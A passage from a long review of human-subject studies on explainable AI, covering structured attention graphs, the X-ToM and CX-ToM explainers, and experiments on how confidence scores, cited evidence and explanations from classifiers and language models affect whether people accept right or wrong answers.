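If either the head or the wing of a goldfinch is enough for the label, a leaf over the head won't change the label. Tests that remove one part at a time, including some in FunnyBirds, can therefore underrate a part that has a substitute. An explanation that shows only the head or only the wing can be faithful and still mislead, as can one that cites the direct score when the parts would have been enough without it.

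Shitole and colleagues' solution is a diagram called a structured attention graph. The top row shows up to three sufficient regions that overlap as little as possible. The rows below show each region with one patch removed, then two, along with the network's confidence for each version. The branches stop when confidence falls below 40%. In one example, the network had labelled a photograph of a seashore as a shopping cart because a fence on the coast looked like one. The network's confidence was 83% when the fence and its reflection were both visible and 52% when only the fence was, so the reflection had added to the evidence for a shopping cart. A box around the fence would have explained the mistake but not shown how much the reflection contributed.

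A study of 60 engineering students tested whether the diagrams help people. The students were divided among structured attention graphs, Grad-CAM and I-GOS. Each student saw ten photographs, along with two copies of each that had different areas covered, and had to choose the copy to which the network would more confidently give the photograph's original label. They answered first without an explanation and then with one.

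The students with structured attention graphs got 8.6 answers out of 10 right on average. Those with I-GOS got 5.4 and those with Grad-CAM 5.3, where guessing would give 5. The students with graphs were also more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, while the other groups were about equally confident in both. A later summary, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), reports that the graphs raised scores from 57% to 86%. It also reports that the two heatmaps lowered scores slightly, though not significantly, perhaps because they drew attention to a single region.

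The effect is large, and it is evidence of usefulness in the strict sense because the students had to predict what the network would do. But the task suited the graphs very well. Students had to say what happens when parts of the picture are covered, and the graph lists the network's confidence in such cases. When a student clicked on one of the two options, the program also highlighted the relevant entries. Another 40 students tried versions without the clicking or without the lower levels of the graph, and did significantly worse than those with the full version. Students still did better with the version without clicking than with either heatmap, so the interface doesn't account for the whole advantage. Students also took longer to use the graphs, and the later summary describes the test photographs as having multiple explanations, which is where a single heatmap works worst.

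A ProtoPNet, a type of prototype network, adds up 2,000 similarities to classify 200 species, and a user who sees the three largest can't tell whether the other 1,997 could have changed the label. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) develops explanations that cite enough of the network's internal comparisons to guarantee the label, whatever the values of the rest. This gives the user a provable claim instead of a report that some patches looked similar. Another set of comparisons might guarantee the same label, so the cited ones may not be necessary. The proof is also only about the network's numbers, so it would hold even if a number called "head" came partly from the stomach.

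## Studies in which people saw all three kinds of explanation

Even a provably faithful explanation may not help anyone, so the three kinds also need testing on people. Akula and colleagues, who turned the inference processes of an And-Or graph into explanations, ran two such studies in 2019. One was a survey about which explanations people choose, and the other was a game called X-ToM, in which a program decides which kind of evidence to show.

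### The survey of 55 students

The survey used YouTube videos from 11 categories of action, such as biking, diving and basketball shooting. For each category, Akula and colleagues manually collected ten questions, each of a different type, and five explanations per question, for a total of 550 question-explanation pairs. They then asked 25 graduate students and 30 undergraduates to pick the correct explanation.

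Four of the question types are about why the model gave one label or didn't give another. Three are objections, such as "I think the person is not sitting", and three are "what if" questions. Besides direct-score, part-based and contextual explanations, there were three other kinds. Common-sense explanations use general knowledge from outside the parse graph. Counterfactual explanations are counterarguments, such as the question of whether a person could exist without a head. Discourse explanations relate one scene to another, such as people entering an auditorium and people coming out of it.

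The table gives the percentage of choices for the four "why" questions and the average over all ten types. The published percentages don't always add up to 100.

| Question | Direct score | Parts | Context | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why sitting? | 23.0 | 3.9 | 46.2 | 26.8 |
| Why sitting and not standing? | 36.5 | 2.0 | 34.6 | 26.8 |
| Why two people and not three? | 11.5 | 30.4 | 4.2 | 54.2 |
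| Why not standing? | 34.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 56.1 |
| Average of all ten types | 17.1 | 7.9 | 13.1 | 60.2 |

For the question "why sitting?", students chose context most often. Akula and colleagues had expected them to choose the direct score, because the question is so simple, but most did not. The researchers conclude that people prefer contextual explanations even for simple questions, but context was the most common choice for only this one of the ten question types. On average, students chose direct scores slightly more often than context.

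The differences between questions make some sense. A score is more useful when the question names an alternative, because people can compare the scores of the two actions. Parts may help with "why two and not three?" because a list of heads and torsos shows how many people there are. The videos may have favored context in the plain "why" question, since a swimming pool is a good clue to diving.

These percentages probably come from very few answers. Akula and colleagues don't give the counts, but the decimals in the first row fit 12 choices of context, 6 of the direct score and 1 of parts out of 26, and those in the second row fit 18, 19 and 1 out of 52. If these inferred counts are right and students had no real preference between context and the direct score, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would still occur about a quarter of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the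 low figure for parts.

The results also call for caution because the text and the table disagree. According to the text, common-sense explanations were among the most popular, but in the table they average only 7.2%, while counterfactual explanations average 37.7%. Somebody probably swapped the two labels. The mistake doesn't affect the direct-score, part-based or contextual columns. The table also has six kinds of explanation, although each question came with only five, so nobody could choose a part-based explanation if the question didn't include one.

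The ranking also depends on what counts as context. A discourse explanation cites another scene, so it is contextual in the broad sense, though not in the sense of citing a parent node. Including discourse explanations would raise the average for context from 13.1% to 28.4%, well above the direct score.

None of this bears on faithfulness, because the students had no way to find out what had produced the model's label.

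### A game with blurred photographs

X-ToM takes its name from theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others perceive and believe. A player sees a blurred photograph and has to answer a question about it, such as whether the person is walking or running. The program has the sharp version and its own parse graph. The player picks questions from a list, such as "Where is the left arm?", and the program answers by sharpening a circular patch of the photograph, which Akula and colleagues call a bubble.

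Each bubble shows evidence from one of the three processes. For a leg, a direct bubble would show the leg itself, while a contextual bubble would show the lower body from which the program inferred the leg. A part-based bubble for the upper body would show the arms and torso.

"Direct" therefore means something different here than in the survey. The player sees the patch in which the program detected something, but never a detection score, so even if direct bubbles work well, that can't show whether "the score for sitting is highest" is a useful explanation.

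The program chooses the kind of bubble, the body part, and one of three sizes and three levels of sharpness. It learned to choose by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favors those that earn a higher reward. After each bubble, the player attempted the task, then rated their confidence and their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The reward after i bubbles was

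reward = (1/i) × exp(success × confidence × satisfaction / cost)

Success is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a confident wrong answer scores very little. Dividing by i favors short games. The cost is the sum of 1/content over all bubbles so far, where content increases with a bubble's size and sharpness.

This formula penalizes a large, sharp bubble less than a small, faint one, at about 0.14 against 0.34 for the two extremes. That seems to conflict with Akula and colleagues' warning that a bubble large enough to show both the left wrist and the left elbow makes it hard to tell whether the program can locate the wrist. A large bubble classed as direct evidence also includes some of the surroundings, so it may be giving the player contextual evidence too.

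The reward does not depend on whether the player understands the program. The explainer learned to help people recognise a blurred photograph, and someone could get very good at recognising such photographs without being able to predict what the program will detect.

### What the explainer chose to show

Akula and colleagues trained the explainer with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, using 1,000 photographs of people doing sports. They report about 2,400 workers in one place and 3,500 in another, though the larger figure may count games. In 500 further games, 55.3% of the bubbles were direct, 23.1% part-based and 21.6% contextual. A typical game had 10.5 bubbles, so the player saw about six direct ones and two or three of each of the other kinds.

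Akula and colleagues take the high share of part-based and contextual bubbles as a sign that such evidence helps explain the image. The claim would be easier to accept if they had trained a version without that evidence.

 The explainer may have used these bubbles fairly often simply because they were available, and direct ones alone might have worked just as well.

One version of X-ToM was trained without its model of the player. In the full version, this model estimates during a game which parts of the scene the player has already grasped, based on the player's questions and the bubbles shown so far. The other version chooses bubbles without this estimate. For a further comparison, three graduate students picked the most appropriate bubbles for each task.

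| Who chose the bubbles | Games | Tasks solved | Bubbles per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ToM | 500 | 81.3% | 10.5 |
| X-ToM without the player model | 500 | 77.1% | 28 |
| Three graduate students | 100 | 78.9% | 6 |

Akula and colleagues describe the two programs' success rates as similar, and a gap of 4.2 points between two sets of 500 games would arise by chance about one time in ten. The player model mainly reduced the number of bubbles needed. The students needed even fewer, so the explainer had room to improve. But both programs could use all three kinds of evidence, so their results don't show whether any one kind was worth including.

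### Justified trust in a trial with 120 people

Akula and colleagues then tested whether X-ToM helps people understand the program. They recruited 120 people with no background in computer vision from a university's psychology subject pool and assigned them at random to three groups. One group used X-ToM, one saw only the answers to the tasks, and one saw the answers with saliency maps.

A saliency map is a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the output. Grad-CAM, for example, starts from a neural network's feature maps, which record where in the picture the network responded to various patterns. It calculates how much the class score would change if each feature map changed slightly, then adds up the maps, weighted by the results. The colours show where the total is high.

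After getting to know the program, all three groups saw new, sharp photographs and answered multiple-choice questions. One question asked in which of four photographs the program would correctly detect the left arm. Others asked which parts of the image were most important for recognising that the person was running, or which small part contributed most to inferring the larger part around it.

The main measures were justified positive trust and justified negative trust. In their simple form, these are the shares of the program's successes and failures that a person predicts, but the trial used a version that adds up three shares, one for each process:

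positive trust = Σ (correctly detected parts that the person expects this process to find) / (all correctly detected parts)

Suppose the program finds the head, the torso and both arms but misses both legs. A person expects the direct process to find the head, torso and left arm, the part-based process to find the torso, and the contextual process to find nothing. Of the four parts found, the person expected three, one and none from the respective processes, so positive trust is 3/4 + 1/4 + 0 = 1. Negative trust is calculated the same way, using the missed parts that the person expects each process to miss. Someone who expects every process to find everything has the maximum positive trust of 3 but a negative trust of zero.

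As printed, the formula doesn't require the program to have found the part by the process the person had in mind. A third measure, which Akula and colleagues call reliance, does make that comparison for each process. It measures how accurately people predict the program's results, so a high value isn't a sign of over-reliance. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review, separates trust from mental models, which are people's ideas of how a system works. Justified trust seems closer to a test of mental models.

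The X-ToM group did significantly better than both other groups on all three measures, while saliency maps were no better than answers alone. The X-ToM group also rated the explanations as more useful, sufficient and detailed, but their ratings for confidence and understandability weren't significantly higher, which is surprising if they had come to understand the program much better.

### Why the gain can't be credited to parts or context

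The trial is decent evidence that X-ToM as a whole taught people something about the program. But the X-ToM group differed from the others in several ways. Its members asked their own questions, got answers chosen for them individually, and saw direct, part-based and contextual evidence. No group saw only one of the three kinds, so the trial can't rule out that direct bubbles alone would have produced the whole gain.

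The test also suited X-ToM, because Akula and colleagues designed the questions to capture people's understanding of the same three processes that X-ToM's bubbles display. A saliency map doesn't separate these processes, and an answer without an explanation shows nothing about them. For example, asking which small part contributed most to inferring a larger one is close to asking people to describe the part-based process.

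In X-ToM's defence, a test of whether people understand how a program works has to include questions about how it works. The question about the left arm is also fair to every group, because it is only about what the program will detect. Scores on such questions alone would show how much of X-ToM's advantage remains, but Akula and colleagues report only totals over the three processes.

The comparison with saliency maps has a further problem because Akula and colleagues cite methods designed for neural networks, and it is unclear how they applied these methods to an And-Or graph program. If the maps came from a separate network, they would have been poor explanations of this program no matter how good the method was.

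*Explainable AI as Collaborative Task Solving*, a follow-up by Akula, Liu and colleagues, reported results for each process separately. Eight people took part in several sessions, each with a familiarization phase followed by a test. Reliance improved significantly after 2.5 sessions for the direct process and after 4.5 sessions for the part-based and contextual ones. The half sessions are hard to interpret, since the researchers measured reliance after each whole session.

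Direct evidence may well be easier to understand, because the other two processes build on parts that the direct process has already found. But people may also have had more practice with it. If the follow-up used the same mix of bubbles as the 500 test games, direct bubbles were about 2.4 times as common as part-based ones. People would then have seen more direct bubbles in 2.5 sessions than part-based ones in 4.5, so the mix alone could explain the delay. The follow-up also had eight people and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may just be familiarity with the test.

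### CX-ToM replaces the three kinds

The next version of the system used a different type of explanation, so it did not settle the question. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the 120-person trial again and then turns to ordinary neural networks, which have no separate direct, part-based and contextual processes to display. Its explanations for these networks, called fault-lines, list the smallest set of features that would have to change for the network to give a different label. For example, the network labels a picture "goat" and not "sheep" because the animal has a beard and horns and lacks wool.

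To find such features, the program collects the image regions that most affected the network's scores and groups similar ones, so one group might contain patches of wool. It works out which groups matter for each class, then searches for the fewest groups it can add or remove, by changing numbers inside the network, to switch the label. The program now uses its model of the user to choose which alternative label to discuss. For a picture of a woman, it would pick "man" if the user already trusts the network to recognise people, and "deer" if not.

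Akula and colleagues tested fault-lines on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, with groups of 12 people without a background in computer vision and groups of 5 people with one. Participants studied 25 pictures with the network's labels, and all but one group also saw explanations. They then predicted the network's labels for 8 new pictures. The table gives justified trust for some of the groups. TCAV explains a label by named features, without contrasting it with another label. CVE contrasts two labels by replacing regions of the picture.

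| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| TCAV | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| CVE | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| Fault-lines without the user model | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines with the user model | 72.1% | 74.5% |

Predicting a label is a better test than the one in X-ToM because it doesn't require knowledge of the processes that one particular explanation displays. Most of the gain came from the fault-lines themselves. The user model added only 3 points for non-experts. Twelve people made 96 predictions between them, so 3 points is about three answers if the score is the share of correct predictions. The user model also added 1 to 4 points in tests on two other networks, but those groups had only two to four people each.

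The scores may be biased in favor of fault-lines, since Akula and colleagues removed noisy features and fault-lines by hand and don't mention doing the same for the rival methods. The definition of the score is also unclear. They describe it as the sum of two percentages, one for pictures the network gets right and one for pictures it gets wrong, so the score could reach 200%, but the test they describe asks people to name the label.

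Fault-lines resemble part-based explanations most, because wool, horns and beards are parts or textures of the animal. Their success isn't good evidence for parts over context, because fault-lines also contrast two labels. TCAV, which uses features without the contrast, did about 20 points worse with non-experts. No group saw a detection score or a description of the animal's surroundings, so parts can't be compared with either.

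### Studies since then

No later study seems to have shown direct, part-based and contextual explanations to separate groups, though one may exist. Researchers more often compare one explanation with none. In *Explainable Goal Recognition* (2023), for example, some participants saw weight-of-evidence explanations of a program that infers what someone is trying to do, and others saw no explanation. Those who saw explanations were better at predicting the program's output and trusted it more. Because the experiment tested only one type of explanation, it couldn't show which evidence in the explanation had helped.

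Researchers have given faithfulness even less attention in studies of this sort. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies that applied theory of mind to interactions between people and robots. All eight involved people, but none examined whether the explanations matched the robot's internal reasoning. The review included a 2022 study by some of the researchers behind X-ToM, but not X-ToM itself.

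X-ToM would need only small changes to compare the three kinds directly. Its explainer already selects a direct, part-based or contextual bubble each time, so a researcher could restrict it to one kind for each group. Each group would need to see the same number of bubbles, at the same size and sharpness, and the test questions would have to be only about what the program will detect. Without those controls, a group that saw large direct bubbles might do best because it had seen more of the picture.

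## Experiments on decisions made with scores or evidence

The X-ToM trial tested whether people understood a program, but most users only need to decide whether to accept its answer. To study that decision, researchers have given some people a confidence score and others evidence for the answer, then counted how often they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. The score corresponds to a direct-score explanation. The evidence only roughly matches part-based and contextual explanations, because most of these experiments used text or tables instead of pictures.

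### A score or a list of reasons

Two experiments from 2020 tested systems that have since been replaced by much stronger ones, but their designs are still instructive. In one, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to guess from old census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each record listed eight attributes, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice records, the workers judged 40 more, earning 5 cents for a right answer and losing 2 cents for a wrong one. They guessed first, then chose between their own guess and a model's prediction. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and the researchers had checked that these numbers were well calibrated.

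Without the score, workers chose the model's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the score, they chose it more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared in groups that had to hand over the decision without seeing the prediction. People should respond to a calibrated score this way, but the final answers were no more accurate.

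Arithmetic explains most of this result. There were only two possible answers, so whenever a worker and the model disagreed, one of them was right. The workers' own guesses were right 65% of the time and the model's predictions 75%, and the model did better at every level of its confidence. So even when its confidence was barely above 50%, it was right in more than half of the disagreements. Low scores rightly led workers to doubt the model, but their own guesses were usually even less likely to be correct. High scores rightly led them to trust the model more, but in those cases they seldom disagreed with it anyway.

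In a second experiment, nine people saw bars instead of a score, one for each attribute, showing how far it had pushed the prediction up or down. They chose the model's prediction about equally often at all levels of model confidence, much like people who saw neither bars nor a score, and were no more accurate than those people. With only nine people in this group and in each of the two comparison groups, the experiment is too small to show that such reasons are useless. The bars did contain information about the model's confidence, since bars of similar length in both directions mean a close decision, but people would have had to add them up by eye.

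### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

Zhang and colleagues measured trust by how often people switched to the model's answer. It is clearer to use "trust" for an attitude, which researchers can measure with a questionnaire, and to call the behavior "agreement", meaning how often a person's final answer matches the model's. Both differ from a correct decision, which means accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one.

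Suppose the reception-desk model reports a chair in 100 frames, but only 50 of them contain one. The table gives invented results for three groups of users.

| What users see | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Label and a persuasive explanation | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Label and informative evidence | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 | 80 |

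The persuasive explanation raises agreement by 20 points but doesn't improve decisions, because users accept ten more right labels and ten more wrong ones. The informative evidence leads to 20 more correct decisions without changing overall agreement. Users might well rank the persuasive explanation first in a questionnaire.

The effect of an explanation also depends on how often the model is right. If 80 of the 100 frames contained a chair and users accepted the same shares of right and wrong labels, the persuasive explanation would raise correct decisions from 60 to 72. Being less critical helps when most labels are right. Zhang and colleagues think this explains an earlier study by Lai and Tan, in which explanations helped people detect deception. The model was right 87% of the time and people only 51%, and the explanations made people more likely to accept both its right and wrong answers.

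### A cited sentence, spoken or written

The other experiment from 2020 found a clearer benefit from evidence. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested a program that answers factual questions using Wikipedia. They hired 75 online workers for each of seven groups and gave each worker 40 questions with the program's answers, half of which were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for rejecting an answer.

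Some groups heard the answers and others read them. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, where guessing would give 50.

| What people received | Spoken | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2 | Not tested |
| Answer and confidence | 68.1 | Not tested |
| Answer, confidence and a sentence from Wikipedia | 75.6 | 74.7 |
| Answer, confidence and a whole passage | 70.4 | 77.6 |
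| Answer, confidence and a summary written by a person | 71.3 | Not tested |

Confidence alone helped, and one spoken sentence of evidence helped more. The longer passage worked well on a screen but not in speech, where its advantage over confidence alone was not statistically significant. Nearly 65% of the people who heard it thought the responses were too long. Listeners can't skim or go back, so the best amount of evidence depends on whether people read or hear it.

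The spoken sentence reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 34%. Since half of the answers were right, the figures in the table imply that acceptance of right answers rose from about 76% to 85%. The evidence improved both kinds of decision, but it helped people accept right answers somewhat more than it helped them reject wrong ones.

Three features of the design limit the comparison. Everyone who received evidence also received the confidence score, so the study didn't test evidence by itself. No group received a written score without evidence, so part of the advantage of written evidence over the spoken score may come from reading rather than listening. González and colleagues also removed questions where the program was right but its passage didn't support the answer. In normal use, people would see such cases and might reject a correct answer because the passage didn't support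 it.

Most of the remaining mistakes came from evidence that sounded relevant but didn't answer the question. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the program answered Saint Anthony of Padua with 37% confidence and cited a sentence that calls him a Portuguese priest and friar. The sentence is about a saint but doesn't mention adoption, and people accepted it. In another case, the program gave 30 as the number of baseball teams in the National League. The cited sentence says that 30 teams play in two leagues, with 15 in each. It misled many people even though it contained the correct answer.

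People were also poor judges of what had helped them. In every group shown a score or evidence, at least 80% of people found the responses helpful. The figure was close to 90% in the group shown the written passage. The other groups gave similar ratings, although their accuracy differed by up to 7.5 points.

### Heatmaps and prototypes of birds

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of test to image classifiers in 19 studies of 50 online workers each. The main tests used four kinds of explanation for networks that recognise bird species. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, and ProtoPNet matches patches of the picture to prototypes from its training pictures. ProtoTree also uses prototypes, but arranges them in a decision tree that checks for one prototype at each step. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

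In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four candidate species and tried to choose the correct species. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in the second task. The table gives percentages.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct species chosen, network right | Correct species chosen, network wrong |
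|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | Not tested |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every kind of explanation. At these rates, they would make the correct decision only 52% to 60% of the time if half the predictions were right and half were wrong.

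Kim and colleagues attribute their results to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. Their design can't establish this, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. They correctly reasoned that such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the names were hidden, but such people may also tend to answer "right". The results are better evidence that the explanations did little to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

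When the network was wrong, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps chose the correct species about as often as they would have by guessing. But when asked which species the network had predicted, they were right 53.6% of the time, about twice the guessing rate. The heatmaps apparently revealed the network's prediction, which helps someone find the correct species only if that prediction is right.

Prototype explanations also require people to see the resemblance that the network has computed. The correlation between people's similarity ratings and the network's scores was only 0.06 for ProtoTree. For ProtoPNet, it was −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. These results agree with the experiments in which ProtoPNet matched a head to a stomach.

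*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people give unreliable answers when asked for fine-grained ratings of something as vague as similarity, and that HIVE sorted the prototypes by class and hid the similarity values the network uses to classify. Both points are fair, and they mean that HIVE tested a simplified version of ProtoPNet's explanations. But Kim and colleagues simplified them because of their pilot studies. A complete explanation for one species has ten prototypes with their source pictures, heatmaps, scores and weights, so a faithful explanation may be more than most people can use.

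The participants still valued explanations, even though these had barely helped them notice errors. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they preferred it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

### Explanations and sources from language models

More recent experiments have mostly tested language models, which can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Some answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. Each person saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

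The table gives percentages. The last two columns are averages over right and wrong answers.

| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | 72.7 | 44.5 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 52.6 |
| With both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 51.5 |

This is close to the invented example. Explanations raised agreement by about 8 points but correct decisions by only 3. Sources lowered agreement by 2 points and raised correct decisions by 8. Both made people more confident in their final answers, even when those answers were wrong. Accuracy was low throughout because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

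The benefit of sources came partly from people who read them, though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they didn't. Careful people may be more likely to click, so reading may not explain the whole difference. The links were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources that language models provide.

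Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but Brazil has 213 million of the continent's 430 million people. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may differ from the other nine in other ways. But contradictions plausibly help people reject wrong answers, because people can notice them without knowing the right answer.

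In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made evidence easier to reach. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims with an AI system's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two passages of evidence that they could open on the same screen. One group saw nothing else. Another group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain. All participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

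The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts. People used correct verdicts 72.8% of the time with the certainty score alone, 76.1% with an explanation of the verdict and 71.4% with an explanation of the uncertainty. For wrong verdicts, the figures were 35.5%, 39.5% and 32.1%. But explanations did change how much people read: 83% of people without an explanation opened every passage, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given explanations.

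Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence prevents the over-reliance that explanations caused in earlier studies. Their results are compatible with this, but every group had the evidence, so their experiment didn't test it. People also accepted far more wrong answers in the experiment with Theta, but that comparison is weak because the questions differed and "do more research" is an easier choice than saying the answer is wrong.

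The certainty score influenced people, who used 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. But Warren and colleagues had balanced certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so verdicts with high certainty were apparently no more likely to be right. The score would have been a more useful guide if it had been calibrated, as in the income experiment.

Participants also reported how much they trusted the system. Across all participants, trust had a moderate correlation of 0.43 with agreement with the system's verdicts, but the paper reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. Both results could be true only if the groups differed greatly in average trust and agreement. The paper reports no significant differences in either, so one of the signs is probably wrong.

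### Showing the case against an answer

An explanation that presents only the evidence for an answer gives people little reason to reject the answer when it is wrong. Adding the evidence against it might reduce over-reliance, and Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of the participants could follow but not solve. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

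Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answers. The second saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generated before answering, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. The table gives percentages.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
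|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. This is encouraging but needs a much larger study, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The difference from the answer-only group was about seven judgments, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten. The full reasoning traces led to just as many correct decisions, because they helped people to accept right answers.

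Palod and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their results support. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and write that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased it compared with no explanation. In their results, false trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. Only the one-sided argument raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted, by about four percentage points.

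Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored highest, at 83.0%, and the full trace lowest, at 56.5%. But a different model had written the argument after seeing the answer, so it could not be a record of how the first model reached that answer. High ratings of this kind are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning.

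### Choosing between rival answers

A program can also show evidence for several possible answers and leave the choice to the user. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed a similar arrangement in quiz tournaments with 16 AI agents and 23 experienced players in nine teams. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from its two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and could change its answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answer 59.4%, and the final answers 81.7%.

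Confidence scores were a poor way to choose between the two AI agents. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different people had built the agents, so their scores were not on a common scale. Teams seldom relied on the scores, and were right 52.3% of the time when they did.

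Explanations that cited particular clues from the question seemed more useful. Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when they saw such explanations. People also favored explanations with quotations and wording similar to the question, but signs that the agent had understood the question were better predictors of a right answer. The study only observed the teams, and agents that cite clues may also be better in other ways, so it can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the agent.

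The two answers sometimes led to worse decisions. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time. No team saw answers from only one AI, so the tournament doesn't show whether rival answers reduce over-reliance overall. The four-species task in HIVE doesn't show this either, because it had no comparison group that faced the same choice but saw only one species.

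In another part of the game, an AI could answer without consulting its team unless the team had muted it. Teams decided whether to mute the AI mainly from its recent record, without seeing any score or evidence for its next answer. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and these teams obtained 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, although they chose the best moment only 9% of the time. A record of past performance can therefore be useful even to people who know nothing about the next answer.

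### From text to pictures

Apart from HIVE, all of these experiments used text or tables, and some of their findings should apply to image classifiers more readily than others. People will probably respond to a confidence score for "sitting" much as they did to a score for a person's income. The score may be more useful with everyday pictures, because the workers in the income experiment had worse judgment than the model at every level of confidence, whereas anyone who can see the reception desk clearly may recognise a sitting person at least as well as the classifier does. When the score is low, such a user can rely on their own judgment instead, which most users could not do with rare birds.

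The benefit of a cited sentence is less likely to carry over. González and colleagues suggest that the sentence helped because it gave people information they didn't have. A part-based explanation that cites a torso and arms usually points to things the user can already see. A contextual explanation that shows the chairs from earlier in the video would be closer to the cited sentence, because the user could check something missing from the current frame. An enlarged view of a distant or badly lit person might help for the same reason.

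The risk that a one-sided explanation will persuade people of a wrong answer probably carries over to classifiers, since it doesn't seem specific to text. Participants in HIVE often accepted wrong predictions, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the study had no comparison group that saw no explanations. Whether evidence against a label would help is less clear, because the arguments in Palod and colleagues' study came from a language model that could discuss the problem itself, while a classifier can list only the evidence it has computed. For the person beside the doorway, that evidence would be that the surroundings count against the label "sitting".

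Users may also catch contradictions more easily in pictures than in text. If the explanation cites the person's legs but the desk hides them, anyone who looks at the frame can see the contradiction.

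## Studies of doctors reading a skin-cancer classifier

Doctors who diagnose skin cancer can also check a classifier's evidence against the picture, but a diagnosis is much harder to see than whether someone is sitting. Melanoma, which causes most skin-cancer deaths, can look very like a mole (nevus). Researchers usually test doctors on dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin, and often use a biopsy to establish the correct diagnosis. Two large studies, from 2020 and 2024, tested scores and visible features this way. Their classifiers are now outdated, but the doctors' reactions are still informative.

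### A probability for each diagnosis

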